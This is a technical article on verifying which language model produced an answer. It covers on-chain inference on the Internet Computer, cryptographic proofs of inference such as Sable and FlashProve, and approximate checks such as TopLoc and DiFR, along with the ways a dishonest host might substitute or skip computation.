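The earliest demonstrations used image models. *A world first*, the announcement of the first one, explains that the demonstration ran on a DFINITY test network because the public network's instruction limit was still too low. Internet Computer shows a face-recognition contract that shrinks a photo to 160 by 160 pixels before giving it to the model, and mentions that contracts can classify images.

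The first language models run inside smart contracts were very small. onicai's *On-chain llama.cpp* lists models that write children's stories. The one with 15 million weights worked in April 2024, while the one with 42 million hit the instruction limit. In *Llama.cpp on the Internet Computer*, the software's maintainer told a developer that a model with 1.1 billion weights would not fit, but a later update made room for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion. The maintainer considers a model usable if it can produce at least one token per call, because the contract can save its progress and continue in the next call.

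| Model | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, April 2024 | 15 million | Runs |
| TinyStories, April 2024 | 42 million | Exceeds the instruction limit |
| Qwen2.5, older software | 0.5 billion | 10 tokens per call |
| Qwen2.5, July 2026 software | 0.5 billion | 28–29 tokens per call |
| EmbeddingGemma (text search) | 0.3 billion | About 126 input tokens per call |
| TriLM, 2-bit | 3.9 billion | Runs; about 5 tokens per call by the rule above |

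The increase from 10 to 29 tokens per call came entirely from better software. The older program processed values in the model's number format one at a time, while the newer one processes several with each instruction. The older program's maintainer traced the difference to this cause, updated the program and measured 28 tokens per call on the public network, independently confirming the result.

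TriLM fits in a contract because each of its weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Its developers trained it with that restriction from the start, so the same approach can't fit an existing model such as Qwen2.5-32B into a contract. Aerni and colleagues regard answer quality as the main limit today. Models of this size can sort messages or search documents inside a contract, but they are weak at reasoning, and a contract that moves money needs good judgement as well as correct execution.

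DFINITY plans to support GPUs in the longer term. The *Internet Computer Roadmap* has a milestone called Cyclotron for running models efficiently on ordinary processors and a later one, Gyrotron, for running and training large models on GPUs. The GPU plan includes a public specification for GPU machines, subnets of these machines and an interface for deterministic GPU computation. DFINITY has since delivered some of the steps planned for ordinary processors, such as 64-bit memory, but the current resource limits don't list GPUs.

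Replication on GPUs need not be expensive. Solberg's whole-number serving program avoids the rounding differences that make GPUs produce different results. Using it to run the 4,096-token request on 13 rented GPUs would cost about 1.7 cents, plus the cost of the chain itself. It would be harder to find 13 independent providers willing to buy such machines and keep them busy.

### A service labelled "onchain"

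The Internet Computer's LLM canister offers larger models than any contract can run. The Internet Computer's documentation labels the canister "Onchain (ICP nodes)", in contrast to web requests, which an external provider such as OpenAI would answer. The documentation recommends the canister to developers who want tamperproof inference, and an earlier version of the page was titled *Onchain AI*.

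When a developer asked for a model that turns text into search vectors, however, DFINITY's staff replied that they could offer only what was available on OpenRouter. They later said they would maintain the "OpenRouter inference service as-is". They also told developers who wanted to copy the design that they would have to run the worker outside the Internet Computer. The Internet Computer's roadmap page, *The home of sovereign AI agents*, lists workers with guarantees similar to those of smart contracts as a separate milestone from the first version, and does not show that work on it has begun.

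The service's models are also too large to run practically inside a contract. *ic-llm 1.1.0*, the Docs.rs page for DFINITY's programming library, lists Qwen3 32B, which could not finish one token per call there. Llama 3.1 8B would produce fewer than two tokens per call, and the service's maximum answer of 1,000 tokens would take it more than 600 calls, or about two to three hours. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B also wouldn't fit in a contract's working memory.

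The documentation does not describe a change from the OpenRouter arrangement to one where the network's own machines run the model outside consensus, though "ICP nodes" could in principle mean that. Such a change would not restore the guarantee, because a node that runs the model alone is a single host, whoever owns it, and the other 12 nodes can confirm only what it reported.

Based on DFINITY's statements, a contract's prompt goes to a worker that DFINITY operates, then to OpenRouter, and then to whichever host OpenRouter selects. The subnet still guarantees that the worker's reply reaches the calling contract unaltered and that the contract follows its own code in response. It cannot verify that Llama generated the reply, that the host received the full prompt, or that anyone used the random seed. Any company on the route could substitute a smaller model, and the subnet would sign the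 result. Availability is also weaker because the worker is a single point of failure, as DFINITY warns developers who copy the design.

One developer pointed out that companies have to pass identity checks and public review before they can run Internet Computer nodes, and asked why the same didn't apply to AI providers. DFINITY had said at the launch that it would decentralise the workers, but when it polled developers on what to do next, decentralisation was one of three options, alongside adding more models and improving the interface.

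A contract can also contact a model company directly. If all 13 nodes send the request, they need identical replies to agree, and DFINITY notes that even providers who accept a fixed seed don't guarantee identical replies. If one node sends it, the contract gets an answer more easily, but DFINITY acknowledges that nothing then verifies that the answer is unaltered. In both cases the company could have run a different model from the one requested. For a large model, the contract therefore needs evidence from the GPU host that the nodes can check without running the model.

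## Cryptographic proof of inference

A host can provide a proof of inference, a file showing that a committed model produced a given answer. The host, or prover, does much more computation than running the model requires so that the verifier can do much less. The verifier may be a user, an auditor or the nodes of a blockchain, and does not need a GPU or the model's weights. The approach works because a few random checks can reveal an error anywhere in a long calculation.

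### Checking one multiplication

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with only 3n² multiplications.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A dishonest host claims that the product is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier then does the following:

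1. It picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 5).
2. It multiplies r by A: 2 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, 4) = (17, 24).
3. It multiplies the result by B: 17 × (5, 6) + 24 × (7, 8) = (253, 294).
4. It multiplies r by C: 2 × (19, 22) + 5 × (43, 51) = (253, 299).

The last two results should match but don't, so the verifier rejects C. The verifier would miss this error only if the second random number were 0. Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. If the verifier draws r from all p remainders, a wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1/p. This probability is called the soundness error of the check. For matrices 5,120 numbers wide, the check takes about 1,700 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

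*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) notes that the shortcut saves no computation when a model multiplies a matrix by a single row of numbers, as it does for each new token, because multiplying r by the matrix takes as much work as the original product. The verifier also has to hold all the matrices, which for Qwen2.5-32B means 32 billion weights.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

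The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum of many terms to a claim about a single value, which removes the need to hold the matrices.

A table contains the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6 at positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The polynomial g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy gives the right number at each position and is also defined everywhere else. The host correctly claims that the four numbers add up to 9.

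1. The host adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, s(x) = 7x + 1. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4. The host now has to defend the claim that s(4) = 29.
3. The host sends g(4, y) = 13y + 8. The verifier checks that 8 + 21 = 29 and picks a random y, say 3. The host now has to defend g(4, 3) = 47.
4. The verifier works out g(4, 3) = 8 + 3 + 36 = 47 and accepts.

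A host that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different line in the first step, such as 8x + 1. Two different lines cross at most once (here at x = 0), so for almost any random x the host still has a false claim to defend, and the verifier catches it in the last step. A table of 2ⁿ numbers takes n rounds. The soundness error, which is the chance that the verifier accepts a false total, is at most nd/|F|, where d is the polynomial's degree in each variable and |F| is the number of values the verifier can choose from.

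Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so sumcheck applies to it directly. A sum of 5,120 terms takes 13 rounds, because 2¹³ is the first power of two above 5,120. Sable, Solberg's proof system, draws its random values from a set of about 2¹²⁴ elements, so the soundness error of one such 13-round check is about 2⁻¹¹⁹.

The last step leaves a claim about the inputs to the multiplication. Some of those inputs came from the previous layer, so the next sumcheck covers that layer. The proof works backwards through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, starting at the answer and ending at the prompt, which the verifier knows.

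Sumcheck handles only addition and multiplication, but a model also rounds numbers and applies functions such as the exponential. For these steps, the designers fix a table of inputs and outputs, and the host proves that every pair it used is in the table. Sable does this with a method called LogUp. If the host looks up 3, 5 and 3 in a table containing 3, 4 and 5, then for any Z

1/(Z−3) + 1/(Z−5) + 1/(Z−3) = 2/(Z−3) + 0/(Z−4) + 1/(Z−5).

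The numerators on the right side count how often the host used each entry. Looking up 7, which is not in the table, would add 1/(Z−7) to the left side, and no choice of counts could balance it. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z.

Arithmetic modulo p creates loopholes that a designer has to close. The numbers 5 and p + 5 leave the same remainder when divided by p, so a host could substitute one for the other and change the model's output. Sable therefore proves that intermediate values stay within ranges where this can't happen. Another loophole is that p copies of the same false lookup add p/(Z−7), which is zero modulo p. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion and the 4,096-token request needs roughly 110 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into 103 groups of fewer than p lookups each.

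### Committing to the weights and removing the conversation

After the sumchecks, the verifier must check a claim about the weights at a random point without having the weights. Sable treats each block of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, computes the polynomial's value at twice as many points as there are weights in the block, and puts these values in a Merkle tree. Two different polynomials agree on fewer than half of the points, so changing even one weight in a block changes more than half of that block's values. An ordinary hash of the weight file wouldn't work because the verifier would have to download the whole file to use it.

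To answer the verifier's question, the host repeatedly folds this list in half, using a new random number each time, until only the value the verifier asked about remains. It then opens the list at 153 random places so the verifier can check the folding there.

The protocol so far requires the host and verifier to exchange messages in real time, which wouldn't suit a smart contract or someone who wants to check the answer a year later. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes of everything the host has sent up to that point. The host can't tailor its messages to the challenges, because changing a message changes every later challenge. But it can privately try many different messages until it gets challenges it can answer. Solberg puts Sable's soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so a host that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have at most a 2⁻³⁹ chance of success,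 or about 1 in 550 billion.

### Short proofs and proofs that keep secrets

People often call all of this zkML (zero-knowledge machine learning), which confuses two properties. A proof is succinct if it is short and quick to check compared with the computation. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. A proof can have either property without the other. Zero knowledge does not hide the prompt from the host, which has to read it to run the model.

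Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals the committed values at 153 random places, four at each. A block of 2²³ weights has 2²² such places, and any half of them is enough to reconstruct it. After T proofs, a client has seen an expected 1 − e^(−153T/2²²) of the places, which reaches one half at T ≈ 19,000. At Sable's cost of 6.4 cents per proof, someone could extract a closed model for about $1,200. This doesn't matter for an open-weight model such as Qwen2.5-32B. The proofs also reveal something about the model's intermediate values, so Solberg warns against putting different clients' requests in the same proof.

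Adding zero knowledge may require little extra computation. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds it to proof systems of Sable's general type while increasing the prover's work by about 3%. Solberg expects to use standard techniques, but says combining them with Sable's layer-by-layer prover needs a separate analysis.

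### What today's systems can prove

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for language models. In early 2025, *TopLoc* estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days, and checking it another 18. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The 2025 zkPyTorch preprint reported 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core but, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, did not describe the experimental set-up. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about 22 seconds.

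The 23-day estimate works out to about 17 minutes per new token. Newer systems avoid most of this time by producing the proof only after the reply is complete. The host feeds the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass and proves that each token of the reply follows from the text before it.

Sable proves the 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a rental cost of 6.4 cents. Across three request sizes, Solberg found that a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same request in the whole-number serving program. The proof takes around 90 times as long as running the request in SGLang, which needs about a second. Per weight and token, Sable is about 44 times faster than zkLLM was for this request, though part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU. Proving four such requests together takes 253 seconds in total and costs 4.4 cents per request.

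The resulting proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Most of that time is overhead in the verifier's Python code, and Solberg estimates that a fully compiled version would take only a few seconds.

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released it in November 2026. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Proving used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model in the serving program vLLM. Sable's overhead relative to SGLang,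 another serving program, falls in the same range.

FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second only when it proves 24 requests together, which takes 223 seconds. Merbaum and colleagues report that a single request takes 58.8 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve is much faster either way than VerInf, an earlier system that needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model.

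Unlike Sable, FlashProve is zero-knowledge, so a company could use it for a closed model. It hides the weights behind a commitment that takes the host 39 minutes to prepare and lasts for about 16 million requests. The model's architecture stays visible. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes to generate could leak information about the weights, a risk this version doesn't address.

FlashProve can't prove the 4,096-token request because its limit is 1,024 tokens. It also proves less about a reply than Sable does. By default, a proof covers only one token, the one the model gives the highest probability after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Unlike Sable, neither setting covers random sampling or the stopping rule, so a host that cuts a reply short can still get a valid proof for the shorter reply.

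*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every generated token of a reply, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Dividing the work between several machines raises this to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute, which could suit a market of many small GPU owners. The proofs described in the project's code repository end by choosing the most likely token, so they too leave out random sampling.

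| System | Models tested | Tokens proved per second | Time to verify | Random sampling covered | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, two Qwen3 models | 44 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 19 s (Qwen2.5-32B) | Yes | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110, in batches of 24 | 17–21 s | No | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, Gemma 3 | 2.9 and 1.4 | 1–3.7 s | No | Yes |

The speeds come from different hardware, so they give only a rough comparison.

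*NANOZK* instead proves a model layer by layer. When layers are proved separately, the verifier has to check that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Otherwise, a host could combine valid proofs of layers that never ran together. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model from FlashProve's, but it hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't test the claim.

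### The accuracy lost to whole numbers

All of these proofs describe calculations with whole numbers, but models normally run on floating-point numbers, so the designers have to build an integer version of the model. Sable gives each row of numbers entering a matrix multiplication a single step size, which is a power of two, and rounds every number in the row to a whole number of steps between −127 and 127. If the largest number in a row is 12, the step has to be at least 1/8. In the same row, 0.3 then becomes 0.25, and 0.05 becomes 0.

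These errors build up over 64 layers. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original and with a standard 8-bit floating-point copy, using the MMLU exam and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU | GSM8K | Same most likely token as the 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 83.2% | 88.6% | – |
| 8-bit floating point | 83.0% | 88.4% | 95.5% |
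| Sable's integer version | 81.8% | 88.0% | 86.3% |

The integer version is somewhat less accurate than an ordinary compressed copy, but most users would probably not notice the difference. Two Qwen3 models also lost between 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points on each test. Solberg traced about a third of the decline in Qwen2.5-32B's text prediction to the 8-bit numbers that determine how much weight each earlier word gets. Using 12 bits there would recover that part but make proofs take an estimated 30% to 68% longer. Solberg has not found the cause of the rest.

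A bigger problem is that a host can't serve the ordinary floating-point model and then prove the reply with the integer version. If each of the 16 answer tokens in the running example independently had an 86.3% chance of matching, the whole answer would match only about 9% of the time. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a similar result for FlashProve, where none of 192 replies from the floating-point model matched the integer model's first choice at every token. A customer who saw the proof fail could easily suspect an honest host of fraud.

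The host therefore has to serve the integer version from the start. Solberg's serving program generates text for one user slightly faster than SGLang does with the 8-bit copy. With 32 users at once, it generates text at 79% of SGLang's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds an objection that applies to hosts with closed models. If a host serves the floating-point model and attaches a proof whenever the integer model agrees with it, every missing proof leaks a little information about the hidden weights and intermediate values, because agreement depends on them. This is true even if the proofs themselves reveal nothing.

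### Getting a proof onto a blockchain

A smart contract can act on a proof only if the blockchain's nodes check it, and each node needs a copy to do so. On a 13-node Internet Computer subnet, the copies of one Sable proof would take up 1.8 GB in total. A contract that kept its proofs would fill its 500 GiB of storage after about 3,800 requests. At 4,096 tokens per request, the seven crypto-native providers' combined traffic in October would generate nearly 8 petabytes of proofs a day.

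Checking proofs would also be slow. The current verifier takes 19 seconds per proof, so it might exceed the network's instruction limit for one call. At that speed, a contract that checked proofs one at a time could handle at most about 4,500 answers a day. FlashProve's proofs are about seven times smaller than Sable's, but they take just as long to check.

A host could instead put only the hash of the proof on the blockchain and keep the proof itself on an ordinary server. People could then check the proof as long as the server remained available. The contract, however, would have to rely on someone to report whether the proof was valid, and the proof was supposed to remove the need for that trust.

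Recursion can make a proof small enough for a blockchain. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the host can produce a second proof that a verifier accepted the first. The second proof can be much shorter because checking takes much less work than running the model. Sable's verifier performs about 4.2 million hashing steps and 11 million multiplications, compared with 110 billion lookups in the original proof. The host can repeat the process until the proof is small enough, and an outer layer can add zero knowledge.

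Solberg has built only the first component of this, a way of proving hashing steps at 2.8 microseconds each. At that rate, the hashing in one Sable proof would add about 12 seconds, plus the time needed to commit to the extra data, which Solberg has not yet measured. Each layer of recursion also adds soundness error. With four extra layers at 2⁻¹⁰³ each, the total would still be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) also uses recursion, in a system that requires no trusted setup, so nobody has to generate secret values and then destroy them.

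### Cheaper proofs that check less

A host can save most of the cost if the verifier is willing to accept a weaker guarantee. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the host run the model as usual and commit to every intermediate value with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks a random number in the output and checks that it follows from the values that feed into it:

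aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where the a's are intermediate values, the w's are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. It picks one of the aᵢ at random, checks that value in the same way, and continues back to the input.

An earlier idea was to check unconnected random values, but experiments showed that the differences between two models mostly appear in late layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass. Following a path connects the output to the input, which the host can't change.

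Generating such a proof takes milliseconds rather than minutes, though the proofs are somewhat larger. The guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, covers only the detection of hosts that ran a model with substantially different behaviour. A host that substituted a closely related model, such as a lightly compressed copy, might go undetected. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, they tried several ways of forging the intermediate values, and the check detected all of them, but they only conjecture that no better forgery exists. The proofs also reveal weights, so they suit open-weight models.

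Song also checks random samples, but it proves each sampled calculation cryptographically. It allows for floating-point rounding, so the host can use its normal serving software. Under the default settings, a host can skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. The system draws 105 samples from each of three groups of calculations. If the host skips half or more, each sample has at least an even chance of landing on a skipped part, so the probability that all 105 samples miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a host that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts would pass with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

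The system's default would catch a host that sends a whole request to a smaller model, since every part of the calculation would then be wrong. But Song also describes an attack in which the host sets the prompt's intermediate values to zero after the sixth of 80 layers. Song estimates that this saves about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while the system counts only around 4% of the computation as bad. Song leaves the attack out of scope as too exotic, though the savings might give a host a financial motive to try it. For a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, one version of the system generates an 8 MiB proof in 450 seconds, and a verifier can check it in 10 milliseconds.

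In the system that Merbaum and colleagues built, the host does the matrix multiplications, and the client does everything else and checks the host's results. Anyone can prepare an encoded copy of each public weight matrix in advance. The encoding avoids the problem with single rows by spreading any error over many positions, so the client only has to check a few of them. A laptop without a separate GPU generated 7 to 15 tokens per second with the 400-billion-weight Llama 4, and the host did almost no extra work. However, the client has to receive the result of every multiplication, and the tests used a connection of one gigabit per second. The system could work well for a user at home, but hardly for a smart contract, because each of the contract's nodes would have to receive the same data.

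### What the verifier still assumes

A valid proof links an answer to a commitment, so it is useful only if the verifier has the right one. For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the commitment from the public files, and a blockchain is a sensible place to publish it. A verifier who accepts the commitment from the host learns very little, because the host may have committed to a smaller model. The same applies to the separate hash of Sable's lookup tables and other constants. With a closed model, outsiders can't recompute the commitment. They can tell that two answers came from the same weights, but must take the provider's word for which model that is. No proof of inference shows how the model was trained.

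The proof also has to describe the function the user wants. Sable's integer function is undefined when certain intermediate values leave their permitted range, and the host then can't produce a proof. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences meant to provoke one. An attacker who knows the weights could still search for one, and a host could use it as an excuse not to answer. The client can check by running the function itself, but only if the weights are public and the client has the hardware.

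The cryptography depends mainly on hash functions. Sable's error bound assumes that the hash behaves like a perfectly random function, which no real hash does. Sable also uses the hash function BLAKE3 in a mode that Solberg designed and no standard covers. The bound of 2⁻¹⁰³ includes a factor of 2³⁰ from a puzzle that a cheating host has to solve before each attempt to get favourable sampling positions. The puzzle increases the computation needed to cheat, but once the host has solved it, the chance of success is nearer 2⁻⁷³.

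The verifier's code has to match the mathematics. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the theorem. The fast C++ verifier agreed with it on every test proof but has no such guarantee. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. Dalal used Claude to check VEIL's main theorems in Lean, and considers the result strong evidence that they follow from their assumptions, but not a replacement for thorough human review.

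A small coding mistake can break the system. In one of Solberg's tests, Sable rejected a forged proof that exploited the remainders modulo p. When Solberg removed a single range check from the prover and the verifier, the verifier accepted the same forgery.

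## Approximate checks of floating-point inference

Anyone with the weights and a suitable GPU can check an answer without a cryptographic proof by running the model again. This takes far less computation than a proof of inference, and the host can keep its ordinary floating-point software. But two honest runs of the same request often differ, so the verifier has to tell harmless differences from cheating.

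### Why honest runs differ

A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits, so a computer rounds after every addition, and the order of the additions affects the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰, because rounding removes the 0.1, and then adding −10²⁰ gives 0. Adding 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ first gives 0, and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

This example appears in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines. Many people had blamed the nondeterminism on the thousands of parallel GPU threads, which finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that most kernels (small GPU programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) give exactly the same result when run twice on the same input.

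The main cause is that the load on the server varies, according to a passage from the post that Willison (2025) quotes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how a kernel splits up a long sum (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). A user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Different chips, software versions and ways of dividing a model between GPUs also change the order of operations.

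Rounding differences between runs are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks. If the two leading candidates score 12.001 and 12.000, a rounding error can reverse their order. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two runs then continue different texts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent the same prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers.

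### Forcing identical results

One way to avoid rounding differences is to fix the order of operations. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It used them to run Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM, and LMSYS then built on them for SGLang. A verifier can rerun a request made this way once and compare the results bit for bit, without needing a threshold or risking false alarms from rounding.

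These kernels are slower because they can't switch to whichever way of splitting a sum is fastest for the current batch. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that the results match only if both sides use the same type of GPU and the same software. Participants in a market of home GPUs can't count on that. Gensyn, a company that builds a decentralised network for machine learning, aims to get matching results across different hardware with its reproducible operators.

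Integer arithmetic, as in Solberg's serving program, avoids the problem because integers add up to the same total in any order, but it is somewhat slower and less accurate.

### Comparing internal values

The other response is to accept small differences and measure them. The verifier feeds the prompt and the host's answer through the model in a single pass, instead of generating its own answer, and examines what the model computes at each position. Both sides work from the same text, so a small difference can't change one token and make the rest of the text diverge.

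A single pass is also faster than generating tokens one by one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on a model trained with the help of untrusted machines, puts the speed-up at as much as 100 times. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts checking at about 1% of the work of inference. But its timings for a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer give 2.6%, with 33 milliseconds of checking for 1,278 milliseconds of inference.

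The saving depends on the length of the answer. In the Qwen2.5-32B example, nearly all the tokens are in the prompt, which the host also processes in one pass. A check would therefore cost about 0.03 cents, which is nearly half the cost of the request but still around 200 times cheaper than Solberg's proof.

The methods differ in which values the host records. In *TopLoc*, the host records values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It records only the 128 largest, because rounding errors mostly affect small values. A floating-point number consists of an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. At the 2,048th token of an answer, the exponents of the 128 largest values matched between generation and checking 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 values in the layer.

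The host packs the 128 positions and values into 258 bytes by finding a polynomial that passes through all of them and sending its coefficients. The verifier finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ. It also compares the mantissas where the exponents agree, and rejects the answer if their mean difference is above 10 units or their median difference is above 8. The request to Qwen2.5-32B would need at most two such records, or 516 bytes, whereas Solberg's proof is 134.8 MiB.

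In the tests, honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels never produced more than 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and substituting a different model produced at least 125. The method also distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic and made no errors in any of these tests. However, the GPU comparisons used only 400 prompts per model, so the true false-alarm rate for a given model could be as high as about 0.7%.

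These are also fairly easy cases. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small in preliminary experiments, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TopLoc's fixed thresholds miss minor changes such as compression. This gap is serious because running a compressed copy of the right model is an obvious way to save money.

VeriLLM compares more values. It divides the model's layers between machines, and each machine commits to the values it passes on with a Merkle root. Several verifiers then recompute the same layers from the same inputs. A run counts as honest if it meets four conditions:

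- fewer than 5% of the exponents differ;
- where exponents match, more than 80% of the mantissas are close;
- where exponents differ, more than 75% of the mantissas are far apart;
- the average difference is within 0.01 of zero.

The third condition fits how rounding works near a power of two, although it looks backwards. The numbers 3.99 and 4.01 are almost equal, but a computer stores them as 1.995 × 2 and 1.0025 × 4, with different exponents and very different mantissas.

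Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on a Mac and on an NVIDIA card and found that 30 of 1,024 exponents differed. When the NVIDIA card ran a 4-bit copy instead, 170 differed. With the thresholds above, the test flagged 1.9% of honest runs and caught 99.85% of the attacks, which were compressed copies and verifiers that skipped their work. Lowering the limit on exponents from 5% to 2% would catch 99.97% but flag 5.2% of honest runs. Even 1.9% is a lot if a flag costs the host money. The results also come from a single small model.

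### Checking without the weights

In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a check for users who can't run the model. It relies on a platform that connects users with hosts and trains several small neural networks. The platform gives the user a secret and gives the host only an encoded form of it. The host feeds the encoded secret and the model's last-layer values for the prompt into one of the small networks, then sends the user the output, which is about 4 kilobytes.

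The user's networks then produce two lists of 128 numbers, one from the host's output and one from the prompt and the secret. The platform trained the networks so that the lists are close only if the right model processed the prompt. The user accepts the output if the distance between the two lists is below a threshold that 95% of honest runs met during calibration.

Sun and colleagues tested the check on five models with 13 to 70 billion weights, using six models with up to 7 billion weights as substitutes. The check flagged 3.0% to 4.4% of prompts answered by the requested model and accepted at most 2.4% of those answered by a substitute. It takes less than a hundredth of a second. None of the substitutes was a compressed copy of the requested model, which would probably be harder to detect.

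Combining several prompts reduces the errors. Suppose a user sends 30 prompts to Llama-3.1-70B and trusts the host if at least half pass. If errors are independent, the chance of rejecting an honest host is about 10⁻¹⁶. But a host that sends 40% of its requests to Llama-2-7B would still pass about 87% of the time, so the rule works only against hosts that cheat on most requests.

### Using the tokens as evidence

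Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, needs no record beyond the answer, provided that the verifier knows the random seed. It relies on how many serving programs choose a token. They add random noise to each candidate's score and pick the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for candidate i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise computed from the seed. A verifier with the same seed gets the same noise, so an honest host's totals can differ from the verifier's only through rounding.

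For each token, the verifier calculates a margin by subtracting the total for the host's choice from the highest total. For example, if the totals are 5.20 for "yes", 5.18 for "no" and 3.10 for "maybe", answering "no" gives a margin of 0.02, which rounding could explain, while answering "maybe" gives 2.10, which is much harder to explain. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, so their margin is zero. The verifier caps very large margins, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on several types of GPU.

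The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The score covers only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Change by the host | 30 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of the model | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
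| Wrong random seed | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A single 16-token answer therefore reveals almost nothing, and a verifier would need about 60 such answers to detect a 4-bit copy reliably. The method missed the change in temperature because honest runs on different GPUs varied too much. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

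The threshold also depends on which differences the verifier accepts as honest. A legitimate serving program from Hugging Face differed from vLLM about as much as 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group for this model, so a host that used it in good faith could fail the test.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, works with far fewer tokens. The host multiplies the model's internal values by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. The verifier does the same and measures the distance between the two results. This method detected the 4-bit copy perfectly with four tokens and scored 0.998 for 8-bit storage with 16, so it could check the single answer in the running example. It also needs 25% to 75% less data than TopLoc. But it can barely detect a wrong seed or temperature, because these affect the choice of token rather than the values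 that lead to it.

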